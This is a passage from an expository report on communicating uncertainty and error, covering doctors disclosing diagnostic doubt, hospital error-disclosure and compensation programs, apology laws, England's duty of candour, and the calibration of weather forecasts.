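The doctor's gender can matter too. In another study in the review, Cousin and colleagues found that male patients were less satisfied when female doctors expressed uncertainty, but not when male doctors did. Female patients did not react this way. If this pattern is typical, female doctors risk more patient dissatisfaction than male doctors do when they are equally open about uncertainty.

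In *To what extent should doctors communicate diagnostic uncertainty with their patients?*, Cox, Hatfield and colleagues (2025) showed each of 111 members of the British public two videos of a doctor explaining test results, either for a headache or for a change in bowel habit. The doctor discussed the remaining uncertainty in one video and did not mention it in the other. The researchers randomised the order of the videos and kept the rest of the consultation the same.

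About 64% of participants preferred the doctor who discussed the uncertainty. That doctor's video worried people more, by an average of 1.14 points on a 0-to-10 scale, and some said they preferred it despite the worry. Trust in the doctor rose by 0.17 points and perceived competence by 0.35, but neither change was statistically significant. The results make a drop in trust of more than about a third of a point unlikely. Some participants found the confident doctor more worrying because they couldn't tell whether anyone had checked for cancer.

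More than a third still preferred to hear less. One said that the extra detail would cause them to "overthink the issue". Neither education nor general discomfort with uncertainty predicted which video people preferred. Cox and colleagues conclude that doctors should err towards disclosure unless a patient has made it clear that they don't want it.

### Why the results conflict

Wording accounts for some of the disagreement. Saying only "I'm not sure," as the uncertain doctors did in the Rochester videotapes, draws attention to a gap in the doctor's knowledge, whereas listing the possible causes of a pain shows knowledge of medicine while admitting that the case is unclear. Gaertig and Simmons found the same pattern outside medicine. The candid doctor in the British videos used both kinds of statement, so blunt admissions of uncertainty may do little damage when the doctor also gives an explanation.

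But wording cannot explain why saying "I don't know" did doctors no harm in Epstein's study but reduced their patients' confidence in Ogden's. The setting probably matters. For a parent reading a short account of an invented doctor, the words "not sure" are a large part of the evidence about that doctor. The patients in Gordon's recordings were seeing their regular doctors and heard the doubt as part of a whole appointment. Ogden also found that older patients with more experience of their doctor tolerated uncertainty better. Emergency doctors, who are usually strangers to their patients, may therefore lose more of their patients' confidence than family doctors do when they admit uncertainty.

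Patients in the studies also answered different questions. Rochester's patients rated their satisfaction after seeing one doctor, and had no way to notice what a confident doctor had left out. The British participants chose between two doctors after seeing both, which made the omission obvious. Real patients usually see only one doctor, as in Rochester. The 64% figure shows what people want when they understand the choice, but it is a weaker guide to how a patient will react to a single candid doctor. The ratings people gave after each video are a better guide, and they showed more worry but no clear change in trust.

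The effects of these differences are hard to separate, because no two of the studies differ in only one respect. The Rochester experiment is also more than thirty years older than the British one, and patients who can search for their symptoms online may expect a different kind of conversation.

### Does gentler wording leave patients less informed?

If patients accept "it's most likely a virus" more readily than "I'm not sure", it may be because they don't notice the doubt in the first phrase. That phrase would then preserve trust by leaving patients less informed, and doctors who adopted it would still be projecting certainty.

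Bhise and colleagues reported what parents thought of the doctor, but not how likely parents thought it was that the child had something else, so their results do not rule this out. The objection is weaker when the doctor lists possible illnesses. "It could be constipation, an infection or, less likely, appendicitis" gives a parent more to act on than "I'm not sure", and parents thought no worse of a doctor who gave such a list than of one who said what was most likely.

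The objection is stronger when a doctor names only the most likely illness. In the British interviews, 47% of the doctors mentioned only irritable bowel syndrome to the man with stomach pain. Some doctors also used vague words such as "sinister" to avoid saying "cancer". A participant in the video experiment complained about this and said they would have been left wondering whether the doctor had checked for cancer.

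Patients can evidently feel well informed without having heard that the diagnosis might be wrong, so that feeling is a poor test of whether they were told. In the video experiment, 76% of the ratings of understanding were 9 or 10 out of 10, although half of the ratings were for a doctor who had left out the uncertainty. The scores were so high that Cox and colleagues could not analyse the difference between the videos.

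A better test would ask patients how likely they think the diagnosis is to be wrong, what else might be causing their symptoms and what should bring them back to the doctor. Researchers could then check whether those who got worse did come back. People who watched the British videos said they would be about equally likely to return after either one. But most said they were very likely to return, which left little room for a difference, and people who say they would return might not do so.

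Until someone runs such a test, a doctor who uses the gentler wording can reduce the risk of misleading patients by also saying what is most likely, naming the serious alternatives and explaining which symptoms would change the doctor's assessment. Checklists for these conversations include much of this.

### Checklists, leaflets and practice with actors

*Development of the Uncertainty Communication Checklist* (Rising, Powell and colleagues, 2020) presents a 21-item checklist for emergency doctors who are sending a patient home without a clear diagnosis. Patients in Philadelphia and Chicago helped choose and word the items. The checklist follows the order of the conversation. After an introduction, the doctor goes through the test results, explains that there is no definite diagnosis, and then covers the next steps, care at home and reasons to return. Other items cover general skills, such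 as making eye contact.

The patients influenced small choices of words. Thomas Jefferson University's *Navigating Uncertainty in Medicine* (2023) gives the example of saying "life-threatening" instead of "serious". A patient who can hardly stand may not believe that nothing serious is wrong, but can accept that the tests found nothing life-threatening.

Many trainees want help with these conversations. *Emergency Medicine Resident Perceptions About the Need for Increased Training* reports that 63% of surveyed emergency trainees felt no more than "somewhat" trained for them. McCarthy and colleagues therefore designed a course around the checklist. A trainee first talks to an actor playing a patient and receives feedback. The trainee then studies an online module and plays a phone game that involves picking the better of two phrases and explaining the choice. Next, the trainee practises by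 video with another actor, who may play the patient as confused, anxious, inquisitive or reassured. Finally, the trainee takes a new test in person. Those who fail keep practising until they pass.

Rising, Cameron and colleagues (2023), in *Communicating Diagnostic Uncertainty at Emergency Department Discharge*, tested the course on 109 trainees. They randomly assigned about half to take it immediately and the rest to wait. When both groups took the test about four months later, 29 of the 55 who had taken the course (53%) met the passing standard, compared with 2 of the 54 who were still waiting. The researchers had expected 35% of the trained group to pass.

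This is strong evidence that doctors can learn the skill, and that they seldom learn it on their own in a few months of work. But the test scored trainees on the same checklist that the course taught, and they knew they were talking to actors. Almost half of the trained group still fell short. By design, the trial also didn't measure patient outcomes, so it could not show whether real patients understood more, worried less or returned when they should.

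Four years later, McCarthy, Hernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Sustained Impact*, surveyed the same 109 doctors. Of the 65 who replied, 74% said they used the skills "often" or "all the time". Even if nobody else used them, that would be about 44% of everyone who took the course, which is a good result for a few hours of training. But the doctors were describing their own conduct, and those who had found the course useful may have been more likely to reply. Respondents most valued the instruction to state clearly that they have found nothing life-threatening or dangerous. This is also the most reassuring item on the list, and a doctor could say it without admitting any doubt about the diagnosis.

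The materials have spread faster than evidence of their effect on patients. Thomas Jefferson University's *Uncertainty Communication Toolkit* offers them for free, and *I Don't Have a Diagnosis for You* (Poluch, Feingold-Link and colleagues, 2022) adapted the approach for medical students, who valued the session but were not tested individually. In 2023 the university was planning to measure what happened to patients after discharge. A questionnaire for emergency patients, described in *Development and Validation of the Emergency Department Transitions Measure* and based partly on the checklist, could help with this.

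Family doctors can follow up a doubtful diagnosis over weeks, so Khazen, Mirica and colleagues (2023), in *Developing a Framework and Electronic Tool for Communicating Diagnostic Uncertainty*, designed a written record for patients to take home. They consulted 69 people, including doctors and patients, and settled on a one-page leaflet with six parts:

- the most likely diagnosis and the main alternatives
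- what to watch for and what happens next
- how soon the patient should expect to improve
- what the examination and tests could have missed
- how and when to contact the doctor
- space for the patient's own thoughts

The doctor dictates the leaflet during the appointment, while the patient listens and can add to it, and prints it at the end. The researchers shortened an earlier draft's general explanation of uncertainty because some patients thought it read like a legal disclaimer. The patients' reaction is understandable, because they learn nothing about their own diagnosis from a warning that applies to every diagnosis.

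Two doctors who had helped design the leaflet tried it with 15 patients, all of whom thought it improved their care. The pandemic ended plans for a larger test. In The Hospitalist, Hardeep Singh, who worked on both the Meyer and the Bhise experiments, called the project "a great start". He also pointed out that many of the patients consulted were spokespeople for advocacy groups and may not be typical. Several had been misdiagnosed, which would give them an unusual interest in hearing about doubt.

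Neither the course nor the leaflet changes what a doctor gains by sounding sure. A doctor who learns to explain uncertainty well can still find it quicker and more pleasant to name a harmless illness. Rules could push doctors to be more open. According to Cox and colleagues, British professional guidance tells doctors to explain to patients when a diagnosis is uncertain, and a 2012 court case in Wisconsin established that an American doctor could have a legal duty to do so. But these rules are hard to enforce, because a patient who hears a confident guess and then recovers will probably never know there was anything to complain about.

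Malpractice insurers may have a stronger reason to encourage doctors to admit uncertainty. An insurer can lose a lot of money when a patient with a missed cancer stays at home because the doctor sounded sure, and it gains nothing from the doctor seeming authoritative. CRICO, the insurer that published the account of Meyer's overconfident doctors, also paid for the leaflet project.

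## Hospitals that disclose their errors

Malpractice insurers lose money when doctors sound too sure of a diagnosis, but can also lose money when doctors admit mistakes. For decades, many American hospitals told staff to say as little as possible to patients harmed by treatment. If a patient made a claim, the hospital gave it to a defence lawyer and later decided whether to settle or go to trial. Critics call this practice "deny and defend".

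In *Attorney openness can actually reduce lawsuits*, the lawyer Richard Boothman complained that hospitals profess openness until a lawsuit looms, when the message becomes "don't talk to anybody". He ended that practice at the University of Michigan's hospitals and introduced what is now called a communication-and-resolution program. A hospital with such a program tells patients about harmful events, investigates what happened, apologises, and offers compensation where care fell short.

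### Why hospitals expected more lawsuits

*A closer look at the role of apology in error disclosure* (2025) cites a survey of 1,500 members of US health plans in which 98.8% wanted to hear about an error as soon as anyone discovered it. Supporters of disclosure argued that it would also prevent lawsuits, because many patients sue to find out what happened.

Studdert, Mello and colleagues tested this argument in *Disclosure of medical injury to patients* (2007) by modeling how disclosure would affect litigation. They concluded that predictions of fewer or cheaper lawsuits "do not withstand close scrutiny". They thought the more pressing question was how much litigation would grow.

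Hospitals have reason to worry that disclosing errors will bring more claims, because few patients injured by negligence ever receive compensation, and some never learn that anyone made a mistake. A hospital saves the most money by staying silent with patients who would never have found out. Suppose a hospital negligently injures 100 patients a year, of whom 10 sue, and then starts telling all 100 about the errors. Even if half of those 10 decide not to sue because the hospital was candid, and only one in ten of the other 90 makes a claim, the hospital will face 14 claims instead of 10.

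Fear of lawsuits may not be the main reason doctors keep quiet about their errors. Thomas Gallagher, a researcher at the University of Washington, surveyed doctors in the United States and Canada. According to *Physicians still resist full disclosure of errors*, those who thought they were likely to be sued supported disclosure as much as those who didn't. Gallagher suggested that medical culture might be a bigger obstacle. Supporting disclosure in a survey is easier, though, than telling a family about a fatal mistake. Benjamin and Gallagher (2026), in *Responding to harm with compassion, accountability, and transparency*, write that people who have made a mistake tend to play it down and hope it will blow over. They add that most harm comes from failures in how teams and systems work. In those cases, each doctor may know only part of what happened.

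### From Lexington to Michigan

The veterans' hospital in Lexington, Kentucky, lost two major malpractice cases in the mid-1980s. According to *John M. Eisenberg Patient Safety Awards. Advocacy* (2002), its leaders then formed a small team to look into incidents that might lead to lawsuits. In one case, the team found that a medication error had killed a patient. The family would probably never have found out, but the team decided to tell them exactly what had happened and to help them apply for any settlement they were due.

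That decision grew into a policy for the whole hospital. The Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care's *Open Disclosure* dates the start of the trial to 1987. It describes how the risk management committee came to believe that it owed the details of its investigations even to patients who did not know that anything had gone wrong. The hospital would have saved the most money by staying silent with those patients.

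Kraman and Hamm (1999), in *Risk management*, described the policy and its possible role in controlling liability payments. Nine years after the policy began, the hospital had gone from the top quarter of its peer group for malpractice payments to the bottom quarter. Some of that fall was probably luck, because the hospital adopted the policy just after two expensive defeats and was likely to have better years afterwards whatever it did. Lexington was also unusual because it treated mostly veterans, and patients seeking compensation had to use a federal law for claims against the US government.

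The University of Michigan Health System adopted a similar approach in 2001 under Boothman. It was a more typical test, because patients could sue its doctors individually, in front of juries.

### What the hospital does after an error

Suppose a nurse at a hospital with such a program notices that a patient has received ten times the intended dose of a blood thinner and is bleeding. The nurse reports it to the hospital's risk managers, who handle injuries and claims. At Michigan, patients, their families and their lawyers can also make reports.

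Staff then talk to the patient, usually before the hospital knows why the error happened. They can honestly say that the dose was wrong, that doctors are treating the bleeding, and that the hospital will explain the cause once it finds out. Guessing at a cause to reassure the patient would be projecting certainty again, and the hospital might have to retract the guess.

The hospital then investigates. At Michigan, experienced risk managers with clinical backgrounds lead this work. *Communication and resolution programs expose hard-to-hear truths* (2025) stresses that investigators must ask whether the care was good, whereas a defence lawyer would ask whether the hospital could win in court. The answers can differ, as when the care was poor but the patient would struggle to prove it.

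If the care fell short, as it did here, the hospital apologises and offers fair compensation. If the patient had received the correct dose and bled anyway, Boothman's policy was to explain why the hospital thought the care was reasonable, and to defend the staff "vigorously" if the patient still sued. Finally, the hospital uses what it learned to prevent similar injuries, perhaps by changing how the pharmacy labels the drug. Michigan linked its investigations to its quality improvement work in April 2002, nine months after the program began.

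Refusing to settle weak claims may make the hospital more believable. Patients learn nothing from a denial if the hospital denies every error, just as an employer learns nothing from the job applicant in Farrell and Rabin's example who claims high ability whether or not she has it. If the hospital sometimes admits fault, and pays when it does, patients and their lawyers have some reason to believe its denials.

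### Claims at Michigan before and after

*Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program* (Kachalia, Kaufman and colleagues, 2010) examined 1,131 claims that patients or the hospital opened between 1995 and 2007. It compared the six years before the program with the period after February 2003, when the program was fully running. The table shows monthly rates per 100,000 patient encounters (hospital discharges and outpatient visits).

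| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All new claims | 7.03 | 4.52 | −36% |
| Lawsuits | 2.13 | 0.75 | −65% |
| Claims without a lawsuit | 4.90 | 3.77 | −23% (not statistically significant) |

Liability costs fell by 59% as a share of the hospitals' revenue, with similar falls in legal expenses and in payments to patients. The median time to resolve a claim fell from 1.36 years to 0.95. The hospitals probably put some of their legal savings into a larger risk management budget.

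These results are hard to reconcile with the prediction that disclosure would bring more claims. Kachalia and colleagues counted claims started by either the patient or the hospital, so if many newly informed patients had sought money, the count should have risen. Claims that never became lawsuits did not increase either.

But the study had no comparison group, and claims might have fallen without the program. Michigan had passed a malpractice law in 1994 that capped some damages and required patients to give notice six months before suing. Insurers elsewhere in the state also reported fewer claims from 2000 to 2007. In the program's favour, the hospitals' claim rate had been flat from 1995 until the program began, then fell and ended up more than 25% below what their own actuaries had predicted. Kachalia told the Harvard Gazette, in *Early action on medical errors cuts claims costs* (2010),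 that the fall might have had several causes.

A before-and-after comparison of one hospital also cannot show which part of a program mattered when several changed at about the same time. Michigan started investigating earlier, apologising, paying sooner and refusing nuisance settlements, and any one of these alone could account for the results. *Medical Error Disclosure Program Cuts Costs, Claims* (Joszt, 2014) describes a later study of digestive disease claims at Michigan that also found lower claim rates and costs. That study adds little independent evidence because it covers the same program at the same institution.

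### Massachusetts and the federal projects

Michelle Mello, one of the researchers who had predicted in 2007 that litigation would increase, later led a study that followed individual cases from 2013 to 2015 in a program at four Massachusetts hospitals (Mello et al., 2017). The hospitals decided that 91% of the events did not qualify for compensation, and the median payment for those that did was $75,000. Only 5% of events led to a claim or lawsuit.

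That study also had no comparison group. A second study, by Kachalia, Mello and colleagues (2018), compared trends at the four hospitals with trends at similar hospitals that had not adopted the program. New claims and legal defence costs improved at some of the four hospitals relative to the comparison hospitals, and no measure got significantly worse at any of the four. The program had no clear effect on the other outcomes, such as how long claims took to resolve.

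This result is much weaker than Michigan's and probably a better guide to what another hospital should expect. Four hospitals are too few to rule out a modest increase in costs. Still, the evidence now counts against the fear that disclosure greatly increases claims, but doesn't show that it reliably saves money.

Beginning in 2010, the US government's Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality also funded demonstration projects. One project in Washington State tried to run a joint program across six hospitals and clinics and a separate liability insurer. Mello and colleagues (2016) reported that the participants resolved some individual cases well but never got the joint program working. The insurer was distant from patient care, some doctors did not take part, and the organisations distrusted one another. Top leaders supported the project only passively.

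The agency then produced a set of materials called CANDOR, which MedStar Health began using across ten hospitals in April 2014. In *A systems approach to communication and resolution program implementation*, Mayer describes how MedStar linked event reports, investigations, conversations with families and support for staff. He also writes that such programs "remain the exception in healthcare", three decades after Lexington.

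None of this shows that patients are safer. At Michigan, incident reports from staff and others rose from 2,660 in the 2001 financial year to 15,650 in 2008. This is encouraging, because staff might have stopped reporting once they knew that patients could be told. But reports had already risen from 360 to 2,622 between 1998 and 2000, before the program existed. More reports can mean that people are more willing to speak up, that more is going wrong, or both. *Patient characteristics of, and remedial interventions for, complaints and medico-legal claims against doctors* reviewed 17 studies of ways to reduce complaints and claims, including programs like Michigan's. No study measured deaths, illness or other patient outcomes.

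### Laws that keep an apology out of court

According to *"Sorry" Is Never Enough*, thirty-nine American states and the District of Columbia have passed apology laws, which stop patients from using a doctor's apology as evidence in a malpractice trial. Legislators assumed that doctors would apologise more if it were safe, and that patients who received an apology would be less likely to sue. The laws don't require anyone to investigate an injury or offer compensation.

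McMichael, Van Horn and Viscusi (2019) tested the effect of apology laws using malpractice claims data that covered 90% of the country's doctors in a single specialty. For doctors who regularly performed surgery, the laws made no substantial difference to the chance of a claim or to the average payment. Other doctors became more likely to be sued, and the average payment to resolve a claim against them rose.

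McMichael and colleagues think the difference may come from what patients already know. A patient who wakes from an operation with a new injury can usually tell that something went wrong, but one whose doctor missed an early sign of disease may not suspect anything until the doctor apologises. If the apology comes without an offer of money, a lawsuit is the obvious way to get some, and Van Horn told Claims Journal (2019) that "people sue for money".

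Ho and Liu, by contrast, found that malpractice payments were about $32,000, or 13%, lower in states with apology laws, according to *Evaluative reports on medical malpractice policies in obstetrics*. But their data came from the National Practitioner Data Bank, a federal record of payments made on behalf of individual doctors and other practitioners, so it leaves out patients who sued and got nothing. The average payment could also fall if an apology prompted more people with minor injuries to claim. McMichael and colleagues had data on all claims, so their study is the better test of whether the laws discourage patients from suing, although it covers only one specialty.

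Supporters also hoped that doctors who felt safer would order fewer unnecessary tests and treatments. McMichael (2019) found no such reduction, and heart attack patients received somewhat more treatment after the laws passed.

Apology laws may nevertheless have made doctors more candid. If McMichael and colleagues are right that apologies alerted patients to possible claims, the laws must have prompted apologies from some doctors who would otherwise have kept quiet. That would be good for patients, but doctors who are sued after apologising have little reason to do it again.

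### England's duty of candour

English law requires hospitals and other care providers to tell patients about certain serious safety incidents. According to the Department of Health and Social Care's *Review of the Duty of Candour in Health and Social Care* (2024), this statutory duty of candour has applied to National Health Service (NHS) trusts, which run the public hospitals, since 2014, and to other providers that the Care Quality Commission regulates since 2015. The department says patients can expect to hear what happened, what can be done about the harm and how the provider will prevent a recurrence.

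Several people who investigate failures in the NHS think the duty has not worked well. Bill Kirkup, who led an investigation of maternity care at the Morecambe Bay trust that reported in 2015, told PoliticsHome that nobody should believe claims that the duty was working. He described the case of Ida, a baby born at one of the trust's hospitals in 2019. Her mother, who had never smoked, told an inquest that nurses had questioned whether she was sure of that. The Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman, who handles complaints about the NHS, also found cases in which hospitals had not followed the duty after avoidable deaths.

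Many people don't seem to know what the duty of candour is for. The government asked for evidence in 2024 and received 261 responses. The main finding is the title of *Only 2 in 5 see the Duty of Candour as being clear*, by AvMA, a charity for people harmed by medical care. Patients and families were more critical than professionals and organisations, according to the Department of Health and Social Care's *Findings of the call for evidence on statutory duty of candour* (2024). People with bad experiences may have been more likely to respond, but the ombudsman's records also suggest low awareness. Fewer than 100 of more than 100,000 recent health complaints mentioned the duty, according to the ombudsman's *A culture of candour and why it matters*.

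Patients cannot complain about errors they never hear of, and the regulator may take years to learn of them. A proposal described in the Department of Health and Social Care's *Health Bill* fact sheet could help by giving the Care Quality Commission longer to bring prosecutions.

The duty of candour was still under review in 2026. In March 2025, health minister Dalton promised in *Duty of Candour Review* that a final report would follow once the government had responded to a separate consultation on regulating NHS managers. In August 2026, AvMA's *Duty of candour* page still described the charity as waiting for the outcome.

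Parliament was meanwhile considering the Public Office (Accountability) Bill, which would place a broader duty on public bodies and officials. It is known as the Hillsborough Law, after the 1989 football stadium disaster that killed 97 people. The bill passed the House of Commons on 14 July 2026, according to Full Fact's *Is the government on track to introduce a 'Hillsborough Law'?* (2026). Officials who intentionally or recklessly broke the duty could go to prison for up to two years. PoliticsHome's *The Hillsborough Law is not being scrutinised enough* (2026) still described the legislation as a bill on 29 October.

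The new duty would not replace the one hospitals already have towards patients. The Ministry of Justice's *Public Office (Accountability) Bill Explanatory Notes* (2026) say that it covers inquiries, inquests and other investigations, and requires officials to come forward if they have relevant information. Valerie Vaz MP's *Public Office (Accountability) Bill (Remaining Stages)* adds that the government plans to extend it to investigations of serious healthcare incidents. The threat of prison might stop a manager from hiding documents from a coroner, but it would do less for a patient whose injury nobody investigates.

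Compulsory disclosure has met similar difficulties in American hospitals. Mello noted in *Full disclosure approach to errors may be costly* that the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, already required disclosure, but hospitals did not fully comply.

### Which part of the programs changed behaviour?

Legal protection for apologies does not seem to be enough, since apology laws did not reduce lawsuits. Judging by England, a legal duty to disclose errors is not enough either.

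Offers of compensation may better explain why disclosure didn't increase lawsuits at Michigan and in Massachusetts. A patient who learns of an error and receives a fair offer has less need for a lawyer. Mello and colleagues concluded from the Massachusetts cases that disclosure programs will not raise liability costs if hospitals keep their promise to offer compensation. Kachalia and colleagues warn that Michigan's results may not apply to hospitals that disclose errors without offering money. But no study has compared hospitals that disclose and pay with otherwise similar hospitals that only disclose.

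Having a single insurer probably made those offers much easier. Michigan employed nearly all of its doctors and covered them through its own insurance company, so the organisation that paid for an injury also kept the savings from avoiding a trial. It usually settled in its own name, so doctors who made mistakes were rarely listed in the National Practitioner Data Bank. Elsewhere, a surgeon may have a different insurer from the hospital and the anaesthetist. Each insurer then pays less if another accepts the blame, and the surgeon has a professional record to protect. The failed project in Washington State faced this problem.

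England's experience suggests that having a single insurer is not enough to make hospitals disclose errors. One public body, NHS Resolution, handles negligence claims against NHS trusts, but the trusts' staff still do not disclose reliably. The comparison is imperfect because trusts share the cost of claims through a common fund, so a trust that avoids a lawsuit keeps only part of the saving.

That leaves leadership, which people on both sides of the Atlantic emphasise. Robert Francis, whose report on failures at Mid Staffordshire hospital led to the English duty, argues that good leaders encourage staff to admit mistakes and learn from them, while bad ones use the duty to find someone to blame. The Institute for Government cites his argument in warning that legislation alone will not achieve the Hillsborough Law's aims. Leadership is an easy explanation to give afterwards, because a successful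 program makes its leaders look good. But in Lexington the leaders' decision clearly came first. They told the family about the fatal medication error when no law required it and before they had any evidence that honesty would save money.

Most likely, leaders have to start a disclosure program, and compensation and a single insurer make it affordable enough to continue after those leaders leave. A hospital without its own insurer could try to get the same effect by agreeing in advance with its doctors' insurers how to split the cost of a settlement.

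### Disclosing some errors and not others

A hospital can announce a disclosure program and still choose which patients to tell about its errors. It would save the most money by telling those who are likely to sue anyway and not telling those who suspect nothing. Its claims and costs would fall, just as they would if it told everyone.

The Michigan hospitals paid an average of 53.2 claims a year before the program and 31.7 afterwards, and the share of closed claims that ended in payment fell from 50.5% to 42.8%. Kachalia and colleagues acknowledge that these declines may raise concerns about whether the hospitals disclosed every error. They also offer more favourable explanations, including fewer injuries and patients who were satisfied with an honest apology, but the data do not show which explanation is right.

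Kraman, who started the Lexington program, now criticises some of its imitators. He told Relias Media that apology programs have too often become a way for hospitals to save money by denying patients the compensation they deserve. A hospital can do this without lying if it apologises warmly to an injured patient who has no lawyer and never mentions money. In Massachusetts, the hospitals themselves judged that 91% of events did not qualify for compensation, and they would have had to pay for those that did. The figure may still simply reflect how often patients are harmed despite good care.

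An outside reviewer could check for selective disclosure by searching a random sample of patient records for harmful errors and asking whether the hospital had told each affected patient. A rise in incident reports would not show that patients were being told, because staff file those reports with the hospital. (Incident reports from AI developers have a similar problem if the developer decides what to include.) Reviewing patient records would be slow and expensive, and some patients would learn from it that their hospital had kept an error from them.

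## Weather services and the Bank of England publishing probabilities

Weather forecasters cannot hide their mistakes as a hospital can, because everyone in town knows whether it rained. Since the mid-1960s, the US National Weather Service has also told the public how unsure it is by including a percentage chance of rain in its forecasts across the country. In 1996 the Bank of England began publishing probabilities for inflation in a diagram called a fan chart. Rain probabilities are now on most people's phones, but the Bank had simplified its fan charts by the end of 2025, and in April 2026 it published no central forecast to draw one around.

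### What "30% chance of rain" means

In an American forecast, a 30% chance of rain is the chance that at least a hundredth of an inch will fall at any given place in the area during a set period, often twelve hours. It doesn't measure how long or how hard it will rain. A forecaster who sees a 50% chance of showers, and expects them to reach 60% of the area if they come, would publish 30% (0.5 × 0.6). A forecaster who is certain of showers but expects them to reach only 30% of the area would also publish 30%.

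Many people misunderstand what a probability of rain means. Gigerenzer and colleagues (2005) asked people in five cities what a 30% chance of rain tomorrow meant. New York was the only city where most gave the standard answer, that it rains on three in ten days like tomorrow. Others thought it would rain for 30% of the day or over 30% of the region. These mistakes probably do little harm, because people get a new forecast every day and can learn from experience how wet "30%" days tend to be.

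### Counting the wet days

Meteorologists check whether a weather forecaster is calibrated by taking all the days with a 30% forecast, counting how many were wet, and doing the same for the other percentages. They call the result a reliability table. Brier's 1950 figures, taken from an early reliability table, showed that forecasters badly overstated high chances of rain.

By the 1970s the Weather Service was doing far better. In a 1977 paper, Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler examined four years of rain forecasts from Chicago and found that the stated chances closely matched how often it rained. They also reported experiments in which forecasters' ranges for the next day's high and low temperatures were about as reliable as the forecasters claimed. Most people's ranges for quantities such as the length of the Nile are less reliable than they claim.

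Weather forecasters have unusual advantages. They answer the same question every day, know how often it usually rains at that time of year, and find out by the next day whether they were right. The Weather Service also graded its forecasts with the Brier score. Murphy and Winkler's data cannot show how much each of these helped, and better computer models must account for some of the improvement since Brier's day.

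In *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers* (2011), Bickel, Floehr and Kim checked almost 13 million forecasts from the Weather Service and two private companies, one of which was The Weather Channel, an American broadcaster. The table below uses figures from *TWC Southeast*, their summary of 365,282 Weather Channel forecasts for six southeastern states between 2008 and 2010.

| Stated chance of rain | How often it rained, all forecasts (1 to 9 days ahead) | How often it rained, forecasts made 9 days ahead |
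|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7% | 14% |
| 20% | 17% | 21% |
| 40% | 52% | 27% |
| 60% | 48% | 40% |
| 80% | 90% | too few forecasts |
| 100% | 95% | too few forecasts |

Among forecasts made nine days ahead, it rained after one in seven of those that gave no chance of rain, and after only 40% of those that gave a 60% chance. The forecasts distinguished wet days from dry ones more sharply than anyone could justify at that range. These long-range forecasts also explain why, in the middle column, it rained less often after "60%" than after "40%". When forecasts made five days ahead gave a 60% chance, it rained 67% of the time. A viewer would be unlikely to notice these errors, but anyone with the records can find them by counting.

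### Why a broadcaster might exaggerate the chance of rain

*Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts* (Bickel and Kim, 2008) had earlier examined the same broadcaster's forecasts for 42 places over 14 months between 2004 and 2006. The channel's short-range forecasts were well calibrated between 40% and 90% but poorly calibrated below 30%. Overall, it overstated the chance of rain, significantly from April to September. Nate Silver's book *The Signal and the Noise* (2012) made the finding famous with the example that when the channel gave a 20% chance of rain, it rained only about 5% of the time.

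Silver argued that viewers blame the forecaster for unexpected rain but treat an unexpectedly dry day as good luck, and people at the channel did not dispute this. A broadcaster that believes the chance of rain is 5% and says 20% therefore gets fewer complaints. The exaggeration adds 0.0225 (0.15 squared) to its expected Brier penalty, which viewers don't calculate. The Weather Service has less reason to exaggerate because it doesn't sell advertising.

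Viewers can decide for themselves how much worse it is to get wet than to carry an umbrella for nothing, and some already do, so the channel has no need to overstate the chance of rain for them. A bride who would move her wedding indoors at a 15% chance of rain will move it needlessly if the forecaster reports a 5% chance as 20%.

This distortion differs from the overconfidence of financial advisers, since a broadcaster that says 20% sounds less sure of a dry day than it is. Both the broadcaster and the financial adviser avoid whatever their audience punishes most. Bickel and colleagues also note a more familiar distortion, in which the channel artificially avoided forecasts of 50%, perhaps because viewers would not consider a coin toss a forecast.

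Murphy called a forecast consistent if it matched what the forecaster really thought, so a consistent forecaster expresses exactly as much confidence as he or she has. In *Verification of Precipitation Forecasts*, Brown quotes Murphy describing leaving out uncertainty altogether as "an extreme form of inconsistency".

Commercial forecasts are not always worse than official ones. In the comparison of 13 million forecasts, the other private company, CustomWeather, did better than the Weather Service two and three days ahead. The Weather Service's three-day forecasts put the chance of rain about six percentage points too low on average. *Verification of Public Weather Forecasts Available Via the Media* (Brooks, Witt and Eilts, 1997) compared about a year of official and media forecasts for Oklahoma City and found that neither group was clearly better. When The Weather Channel later forecast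 a 20% chance of rain in the Southeast, it rained 17% of the time, so those forecasts exaggerated only slightly. Those figures cover different places and years from the 2008 study, so they don't show that the channel began to exaggerate less.

### Do probabilities help people decide, and do they protect trust?

Suppose salting a road costs $1,000 and leaving it to ice over costs $6,000. The road manager should salt whenever the chance of ice is above one in six. A forecast low of 34°F, just above freezing, isn't enough to decide, but a forecast 25% chance of freezing means the manager should salt.

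In three experiments, Joslyn and LeClerc (2012), in *Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error*, had participants decide whether to salt roads after seeing the forecast overnight low. Some also saw the probability of freezing, and some received advice about whether to salt, much like an official warning. People who saw probabilities salted more often when it was needed and less often when it wasn't, and they trusted the forecast more.

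Joslyn and LeClerc also varied how accurate the forecasts were. People who saw only temperatures became reluctant to act when the errors grew. Probabilities reduced this reluctance but did not remove it. One reason, suggested earlier in *The Effects of the Use of Uncertainty Estimates on Weather-Related Decision-Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2011), is that a forecast may seem more correct if the weather falls within a range the forecaster gave in advance. Similarly, people forgave a courtroom witness who made a mistake after admitting to being unsure.

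*Communicating Weather Uncertainty* (Grounds, 2016) examined the common worry that people who are bad with numbers won't benefit from probability forecasts. In the version that Grounds and Joslyn published in 2018, probabilities improved decisions for all but people with extremely low numeracy scores, and made no group's decisions worse. But the participants made the same simple choice many times and were told the costs, which is seldom true of real decisions about the weather.

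Van der Bles and colleagues (2020) tested whether admitting uncertainty reduces trust in official figures on subjects such as unemployment and migration. Their five experiments had 5,780 participants, and one ran on the BBC News website. Some participants read a number with a range around it, and others read the number with a statement that it could be somewhat higher or lower, with no indication of how much. Both groups noticed the uncertainty, but trust in the number and its source fell only slightly, and mostly among those who had read the statement.

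These experiments concerned estimates of things that had already happened, whereas a forecast eventually turns out right or wrong. Still, the experiments suggest that a public body loses little trust by publishing a numerical range, and may lose more by expressing the same doubt in words. The Bank of England's recent changes go partly in the opposite direction.

### How the fan chart worked

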